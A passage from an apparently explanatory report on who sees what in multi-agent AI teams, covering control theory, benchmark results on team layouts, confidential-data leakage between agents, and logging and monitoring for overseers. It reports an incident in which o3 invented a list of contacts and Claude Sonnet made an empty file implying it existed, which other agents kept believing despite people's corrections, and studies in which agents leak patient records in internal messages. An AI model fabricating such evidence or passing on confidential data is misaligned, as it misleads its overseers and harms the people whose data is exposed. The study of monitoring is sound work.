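As an example of nesting, suppose agent 1 has 20 possible observations, and agent 2 sees agent 1's observation plus one of its own, which also has 20 possible values. Each agent has two actions. There are 2⁴²⁰ joint policies, but we can solve for each of agent 1's observations separately. For each of agent 1's two actions, we find agent 2's best response to each of its own 20 observations, then keep whichever of agent 1's actions gives the better total. This takes 20 × 2 × 20 × 2 = 1,600 evaluations. It works because agent 2 always knows what agent 1 observed,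 so it can choose its responses separately for each of agent 1's observations.

Any one of the three structures, together with informative observations and suitable sharing, is enough to find a nearly team-optimal policy in quasi-polynomial time. In Liu and Zhang's examples, information reaches the other agents immediately or after a short delay that grows at most logarithmically with the number of steps. Sharing everything one step late isn't enough by itself, because each agent's latest observation is still private and the team faces a new version of the static problem at every step.

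### Learning what to communicate

Sharing everything can use too many resources, so we might let the agents decide what to send. Sudhakara and colleagues study two agents that each see their own local state and can exchange states, with a penalty for each exchange. Their coordinator issues one prescription for whether to communicate and another for how to act afterwards. They prove that each agent can ignore its own past states and actions, and they give an exact method for finding the best policies. The method can be slow, because an agent with 20 possible local states has 2²⁰, or about a million, possible rules for when to communicate.

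Liu and colleagues show that planning what to communicate is intractable in general if the information structure is nonclassical before the agents send any additional messages. The problem is PSPACE-hard even when observations are informative. If messages carry a large penalty, the agents may never send enough of them to remove the original difficulty.

Planning can also be hard for partially nested teams. If a testing agent posts its results only when a test fails, the other agents can infer from its silence that the tests passed. Liu and colleagues prove that planning is NP-hard if agents can use their private information in this way to decide what to send. They avoid this by requiring the decision to depend only on common information. For example, the testing agent could post its latest results every fifth step, or whenever the shared log shows that someone has changed the code. The results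 can still be private until the agent posts them.

Under this restriction, nearly team-optimal policies can be found in quasi-polynomial time for several partially nested arrangements. This requires further assumptions, including that observations are informative and that prescriptions are easy to choose at each step.

They also tested a learning method on two small problems in which agents already shared their information one step late. In ten steps of the tiger puzzle, with rewards rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the agents scored 3.31 without additional messages, 3.69 after deductions when messages carried a small penalty, and 3.87 when they shared everything without penalty. On a three-by-three grid, messages with a small penalty raised the score from 0.73 to 1.03, but sharing everything reduced it to 0.15. Extra information can't hurt ideal agents, so the drop suggests that the learning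 method had trouble using so much of it, even in a very small problem.

### Information forks

Computer scientists in *program synthesis* have found a similar line between tractable and intractable cases. They ask whether a computer can write programs for several processes that will meet a specification forever, whatever inputs arrive from outside. Pnueli and Rosner proved in 1990 that this problem is undecidable even for two processes that receive separate inputs and can't communicate.

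The proof resembles the tiling quiz. The specification can require each process to output successive stages of some computation. Neither process can observe which stage the other is outputting, so their outputs are guaranteed to fit together only if both follow the real computation. Since the processes run forever, that computation can be arbitrarily long, and deciding whether suitable programs exist would require deciding whether an arbitrary program ever stops. A finite-horizon Dec-POMDP is decidable because it has only finitely many joint policies.

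In 2005, Finkbeiner and Schewe proved that synthesis is decidable for an arrangement of processes if and only if the arrangement has no *information fork*. A fork exists when two processes can each receive information from outside that the other doesn't get. Without a fork, we can rank the processes by how much they know, much as in Liu and Zhang's nested teams.

For example, suppose a planner passes instructions to a coder, who passes code to a reviewer, and only the planner receives outside input. The planner can work out everything the others will see, so there is no fork. If the coder also searches the web, it learns things the planner doesn't know, which creates a fork. Witsenhausen's problem has a similar fork, because only agent 1 sees X₀ and only agent 2's observation contains the noise. Ordinary delegation to subagents that read different files also creates a fork.

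Removing forks makes the problem solvable in principle but not necessarily fast. Even for a simple chain of processes, the time needed to solve it can grow as a tower of exponentials (2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2, and so on) that gets taller with each additional process. Synthesis also requires a guarantee that holds for every possible input, which is much stricter than the good average performance most teams need.

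The table compares what each arrangement requires the agents to share. The complexity results are for the worst case.

| Condition | Difficulty | What the agents must share |
|---|---|---|
| Partially nested, with a linear system, Gaussian randomness and quadratic cost | Linear policies are optimal | Each agent's information, with everyone its actions affect |
| Quadratic invariance, for linear policies | Convex search | Measurements, at least as fast as the effects of actions spread |
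| Free and complete communication, state fully visible to the team | P-complete | Every observation, before the next action |
| Free and complete communication, state partly visible to the team | PSPACE-complete | Every observation, before the next action |
| Independent transitions and observations, state fully visible to the team | NP-complete | Nothing during the run |
| The same, with one goal and equal action costs | P-complete | Nothing during the run |
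| Informative observations and one of Liu and Zhang's three structures | Quasi-polynomial for a nearly optimal policy | Enough of the history, at once or after a short delay |
| Learning what to communicate, nonclassical | PSPACE-hard | For the agents to decide |
| Learning what to communicate, some partially nested teams | Quasi-polynomial for a nearly optimal policy | Some information by default, and more according to rules based on common information |
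| Program synthesis without information forks | Decidable, but possibly extremely slow | Enough to rank the processes by what they know |

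## Choosing who sees what in a deployed agent team

Developers usually start by choosing a layout, such as a pipeline or an orchestrator with subagents, and the layout determines the information structure, meaning who sees what. A small change to the layout can move a team into an easier class of problem, but this often requires agents to share more information, which has drawbacks.

### Pipelines that pass on their inputs

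In a sequential pipeline, each agent usually receives only the previous agent's output, so the information structure is nonclassical. Suppose a planner reads a customer's emails and writes a specification, a coder writes a program from it, and a reviewer checks the program. If the planner misread an email, the other two can't tell, because they never saw it.

To fix this, each agent can pass on its inputs along with its output. The coder then gets the emails as well as the specification, and the reviewer gets the program and everything the coder read. This makes the information structure classical, so the overseer can plan for the pipeline as if it were one agent with full memory. The reviewer can check the program against the emails, and anyone investigating a failure can see what each agent was given. But the agents have to read more. If each of five agents adds 20,000 tokens of new material,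 the last one has to read 100,000, and the five together read 300,000 instead of 100,000.

Some companies' customer-facing systems already come close to this, according to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*. A router agent sends a query to a specialist along with the full original context, and often only one agent is active at a time. The specialist then knows everything the router knew, unless the router first looked something up, such as the customer's records. In that case, the specialist needs the search results too.

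### Orchestrators that keep full transcripts

Ordinary delegation is nonclassical in both directions. It would become partially nested if the orchestrator gave each subagent its whole conversation and each subagent returned its full transcript. Subagents running at the same time wouldn't need to know about one another, as long as they worked on separate files and couldn't affect each other.

But if ten subagents each read 80,000 tokens, the orchestrator would have to read 800,000, which defeats much of the purpose of delegating. A less demanding change is to store the transcripts where the overseer can consult them. The overseer can then trace a false statement back to the subagent that introduced it, though coordination gets no easier because the orchestrator still acts on summaries. The overseer can also check a summary by sending an isolated subagent to read a few of the same files.

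The orchestrator can make coordination easier without adding more reading by dividing the task so that the subagents' parts barely interact. Planning is then closer to the case of independent agents, which is NP-complete, than to the general case, which is NEXP-complete.

### Shared boards that record observations

Peers can also work through a shared board, such as a forum, task list or code repository, which is their common information. If they post only their conclusions, the information structure is nonclassical, and neither the other agents nor the overseer can tell what evidence an entry is based on.

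*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* describes a case from AI Village, a public experiment in which models from several companies share a digital environment. In mid-2025, four agents were organizing an event when OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts. It asked Claude Sonnet, which created an empty file whose name suggested it held the contacts, to look up the list. Agents that came across the file took it as proof that the list was real. The four agents searched for the list for four days, although people repeatedly told them it didn't exist.

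All the agents could see the file, but only Claude Sonnet had seen that there was nothing to put in it. Software that automatically posted every agent's observations and actions, even one step late, would have revealed this. An overseer can also interpret such a log without knowing the agents' policies, though coordinating the agents can still be hard. A lock that lets only one agent edit the shared files at a time would partly create one of the structures that Liu and Zhang found tractable.

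### Narrow interfaces between organizations

When agents belong to different organizations, each organization sees only its own agents' logs and the messages that pass between organizations. The information structure is nonclassical, and the agents may not share a goal, so they may not be a team. No overseer can choose every agent's policy, and none can test the whole system or trace a failure into another organization without that organization's consent.

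Even a message that both sides can read may mislead them. In an example from *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a buyer's agent orders coffee with a quantity of 18 and a delivery date of 03-07-2026. The buyer means 18 bags on 7 March, but the supplier's agent understands 18 crates on 3 July, and their logs would still match. Unlike Witsenhausen's agents, separate organizations have no designer to decide what each signal means, so they have to agree on it explicitly.

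Sharing everything is seldom acceptable here, and it wouldn't give the agents a common goal. Limiting how they can affect each other is more practical. If the only link is an order form with agreed fields, each organization can treat the other as an outside source of orders and plan for its own agents separately. The buyer can also verify that its purchasing agent isn't permitted to spend more than a fixed amount, whatever the supplier's agent does.

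### How the layouts compare in tests

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four kinds of team in 260 combinations of model, layout and benchmark. The models included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. All the layouts had the same tools and total computing budget. In *independent* teams, the agents never communicated, and their answers were joined together without being compared. *Centralized* teams had an orchestrator, and in *decentralized* teams every agent could message every other. *Hybrid* teams had an orchestrator and allowed some messages between peers.

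The table gives average success rates on five of the six benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Single agent | Independent | Centralized | Decentralized |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent (financial analysis) | 35% | 55% | 63% | 61% |
| BrowseComp-Plus (web research) | 32% | 21% | 32% | 35% |
| WorkBench (office tasks) | 63% | 56% | 62% | 66% |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 52% | 44% | 51% | 49% |
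| PlanCraft (crafting items in Minecraft) | 57% | 17% | 28% | 33% |

Teams that communicated did better than independent teams on all five benchmarks. On the sixth, Terminal-Bench, independent teams scored 35 per cent, single agents 34 per cent and centralized teams 28 per cent. Using a team made almost no difference on average across all the benchmarks and layouts.

The large gain in financial analysis and the large loss in crafting fit the theory fairly well. A financial question divides into parts that agents can investigate separately, such as news, company filings and effects on operations. In crafting, each step depends on the last. A single agent could make a diorite wall in three steps by looking up the recipe, placing the materials and crafting the item. A centralized team gave the recipe to one agent, the inventory to a second and the crafting to a third. The agents then had to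 exchange messages to combine information that one agent could have had from the start.

A single agent could see everything it needed in these benchmarks, so the comparison shows what happens when a designer chooses to split up a task. It is weaker evidence about teams whose members unavoidably start with different information. The differences in the software results are also too small to rank the communicating layouts, given that each model attempted only 20 tasks.

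Coordination also added overhead compared with a single agent: 58 per cent for independent teams, 263 per cent for decentralized ones, 285 per cent for centralized ones and 515 per cent for hybrids.

Kim and colleagues also report that independent teams amplify errors by a factor of 17.2 and centralized teams by only 4.4. These figures are estimates, based on the text of the runs, of how much extra work coordination failures cause. Teams failed tasks only about 1.1 to 1.3 times as often as single agents. The amplification figures also didn't help predict success once the analysis accounted for other features of the teams.

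The study's statistical model correctly predicted the best layout for 87 per cent of the configurations held back for testing, but explained only 37 per cent of the variation in success rates. The model suggests that extra agents tend to stop helping once a single agent succeeds more than about 45 per cent of the time. If this still holds, stronger models should make teams unnecessary for many tasks that one agent can see in full.

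### What internal messages reveal

More sharing also means more places for confidential information to leak. El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah (2026), in *AgentLeak*, tested this with 1,000 scenarios from healthcare, finance, law and corporate work. A typical scenario contained 29 sensitive pieces of information, of which the task required only three. Five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, attempted each scenario both as a single agent and as a coordinator with one worker. A run counted as a leak if any unnecessary item appeared in the place being checked:

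| Where the information appeared | Share of runs with a leak |
|---|---|
| Single agent's final output | 43.2% |
| Team's final output | 27.2% |
| Team's shared memory | 46.7% |
| Messages between the team's agents | 68.8% |

The team's final answers leaked less than the single agent's, but its internal messages leaked much more. In 41.7 per cent of all runs, the final output was clean while a message or the shared memory contained information it shouldn't have. An overseer who checked only final outputs would therefore miss about three in five of the team runs with a leak. The main cause was agents passing on too much context, rather than attacks. Messages leaked in 69.3 per cent of runs without any attack and 66.3 per cent of those with the strongest attacks. In a healthcare workflow that El Yagoubi and colleagues audited, a scheduling agent produced a harmless appointment confirmation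 after sending a patient's complete medical record to another agent.

This definition of a leak is strict, because it counts information that may never have left the company. It also conflicts with the advice to pass on every input. A pipeline that followed that advice would make partial nesting easier to achieve but would fail this test nearly every time.

One option is to limit what the first agent sees. If the scheduling agent receives only the patient's name and preferred times, it can pass on everything it knows without exposing a diagnosis. The next agent then knows everything the first one knew, and both see only what they need. This works when someone can tell in advance what the task requires, which is easier for booking appointments than for research.

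Filtering messages is the alternative. El Yagoubi and colleagues tried a filter on internal channels in 120 scenarios. Leaks on those channels fell from 31.5 to 2.4 per cent, but task success also fell, from 78.6 to 73.9 per cent, mostly because the filter blocked information that agents legitimately needed.

A filter can preserve more permitted disclosures if it takes the recipient into account. Ogundoyin and Ikram (2026), in *When Agents Talk, Secrets Travel*, ran 485 scenarios with different layouts of agents. Adding agents to a basic pair hardly changed the overall rate of leaks, but protected information reached the added agents in up to 52.2 per cent of cases. Their filter removes an item only if the recipient isn't authorized to have it. It preserved 94.1 per cent of permitted disclosures, compared with 20.5 per cent for a filter that removed every sensitive item it detected. Both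 filters reduced unauthorized disclosures from 96.7 to about 29 per cent. Nearly all the remaining ones involved items the detector had missed, so a better rule about recipients wouldn't have stopped them.

### Reading time and shared mistakes

Even when nothing is confidential, a person or a model has to read what the agents share. The 800,000 tokens from ten subagents are roughly 600,000 words, which would take a person about 40 hours to read at 250 words a minute. A model can read them far faster if they fit in its context window, but it may still overlook what matters.

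Sharing can also make agents' mistakes more alike. Suppose three reviewers each make the wrong decision 10 per cent of the time. A majority vote is wrong 2.8 per cent of the time if their errors are independent, but if they always make the same errors, it is wrong as often as a single reviewer. Real models fall in between. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* cites a study of more than 350 language models in which two models that were both wrong gave the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time.

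Reading each other's conclusions makes this worse, because models tend to move towards the apparent consensus. The guidance recommends that agents answer before they see anyone else's answer, and that designers vary the models and prompts. Reviewers can still all receive the source documents at the start, which the hidden-profile results support, and exchange their conclusions only after each has committed to one.

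### When more information makes everyone worse off

Extra information can't hurt a team of ideal agents, but it may hurt agents with different goals. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in three simulated markets, with each agent told to maximize its own gain. The experiments varied how much the agents knew about one another while keeping the rules fixed.

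One market was an auction with three buyers and three sellers. Each buyer knew what the item was worth to it, and each seller knew its own cost. With *coarse* information, the agents also knew how the buyers ranked by value and the sellers by cost. With *full* information, they knew every value and cost exactly. Each agent then submitted one price, and a buyer and seller traded only if the buyer offered at least what the seller asked.

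Claude Opus 5.5 agents achieved 95 per cent of the possible gains with coarse information but only 64 per cent with full information. For Grok 4.7 agents, the share fell from 97 to 62 per cent. With full information, the agents bargained more greedily. Suppose an item is worth 80 to a buyer and costs a seller 40. Any price in between benefits both. But if the buyer knows the seller's cost and offers 45, while the seller knows the buyer's value and asks for 75, they don't trade and lose the whole gain of 40.

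The effect depended on the model and the market. In a second experiment, two agents exchanged goods after a short negotiation. Moving from coarse to full information reduced GPT-6 Sol's total gains from 98 to 91 per cent of the maximum but raised Claude Sonnet 5's from 72 to 86 per cent. In the third, a buyer and a seller bargained over one price, and the score rewarded agreements that divided the gain evenly. When the agents could send up to six messages, full information raised GPT-6 Sol's score from 0.71 to 0.83 but lowered Grok 4.7's from 0.71 to 0.17.

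These results apply most directly to agents from different organizations. A marketplace operator could reveal only that a profitable deal exists, or give the exact figures to a mediator that keeps them private and proposes terms. The right choice may change when a participant switches models, so the operator would have to retest it.

### What official guidance recommends

The Australian government commissioned *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* from Gradient Institute and published it in August 2026. It offers optional controls that organizations can choose based on how much harm a failure could do and whether one organization governs all the agents.

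To help with attribution, the guidance suggests logging each agent's actions, messages, intermediate outputs and relevant context, and giving every running copy of an agent its own identity. The TraceElephant tests showed that the context is especially valuable. The guidance also suggests recording what each agent inferred from the messages it received. This could help an overseer who doesn't know the agents' policies, although the guidance acknowledges that a model's stated reasoning doesn't always match what it acts on.

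The guidance is too optimistic in treating both incomplete records and hard-to-identify decisive steps as record-keeping problems. Better records solve the first problem but can't fully solve the second, since TraceElephant's annotators often disagreed even with complete traces. For failures with no decisive step, the guidance attributes the outcome to the participating agents together. It also recommends deciding in advance which people will be accountable. That suits cases like the two-alarm failure, where no agent is at fault.

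It also recommends *structured handoffs*, in which agents fill in a form with fixed fields instead of writing free text. In one example, a contractor asks a chatbot for a flight to Sydney, and the chatbot sends a free-text request to a booking agent. The booking agent assumes the traveller is an executive leaving from head office and buys a business-class ticket from the wrong airport. With a form, the booking agent would see that the departure airport was blank and ask for it.

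A form shows when information is missing, but only if its designer knew that the information would matter. In the hidden-profile task about places of refuge, nobody would have thought to include a field for the height of a river below a bridge. Forms therefore work best for routine jobs. They don't make the information structure classical, because the sender may know something important that fits none of the fields.

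Other recommendations follow the theory more closely. The guidance recommends testing the assembled system, since agents that are safe individually can form an unsafe team. It suggests limiting how much each human reviewer has to approve, and planting known errors to measure how many the reviewers catch. When several organizations are involved, it proposes a shared log in which each organization signs the record of its own agents' actions. Signatures make it hard to change the record later, but they don't prove that the record was true. They also can't show what information another organization's agent had unless that organization agreed to log the agent's inputs.

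### Can an overseer log everything?

Srikumar and Nguyen (2026), in *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take*, argue that full logging isn't practical. They imagine a bank whose agents check new clients' identities and credit histories. Recording every model call, reasoning step and tool use would cost too much to store and process, and much of the data would belong to other companies. They recommend monitoring high-stakes agents more closely than an agent that summarizes meetings, for example, and leaving some reasoning steps and tool calls out of the logs. They note that cybersecurity teams faced a similar volume of data and learned to sample it, for example by logging one network packet in a thousand.

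*Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* is more hopeful about teams inside one organization, where it considers attribution tractable with the right infrastructure. It notes that AIUC-1, a standard for AI agents, already requires logging the full chain of execution. Across organizations, it agrees that records often can't be linked unless the participants build shared systems.

The two views are closer than they seem, because storing a log, analysing it and reading it take very different amounts of resources. At about four bytes per token, the 800,000 tokens from ten subagents take up 3.2 megabytes, so a company that ran such a team a thousand times a day would store 3.2 gigabytes of text daily. A careless design could store far more by saving the whole input to every model call. If an agent makes 100 calls while its context grows steadily to 80,000 tokens, this design stores about 4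 million tokens, while saving each new item once, with a note of which calls included it, stores only 80,000.

Analysis takes more resources, but it doesn't have to be equally thorough everywhere. Srikumar and Nguyen report that Anthropic reduced the computing overhead of one of its monitoring systems from 23 per cent to about 1 per cent by running a light check on all traffic and a thorough check only on traffic that looked risky. Human reading time is the scarcest resource, and an overseer can reserve it for failures and a small random sample.

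It is much safer to record every run in full and read only a sample than to record only a sample. Logging one run in a thousand gives a good estimate of how often a common problem occurs, but if a run deletes a customer's data, there is a 99.9 per cent chance that it was not recorded. The overseer could delete the full traces after a few weeks unless something went wrong.

Full logs create another store of confidential information. El Yagoubi and colleagues checked system logs in a smaller sample and found unnecessary sensitive data in more than 60 per cent of scenarios for every model. An overseer can reduce this risk by restricting who may open the logs. The overseer can also have agents work with placeholders, such as a customer number, while separate software inserts the real details only where an authorized recipient needs them.
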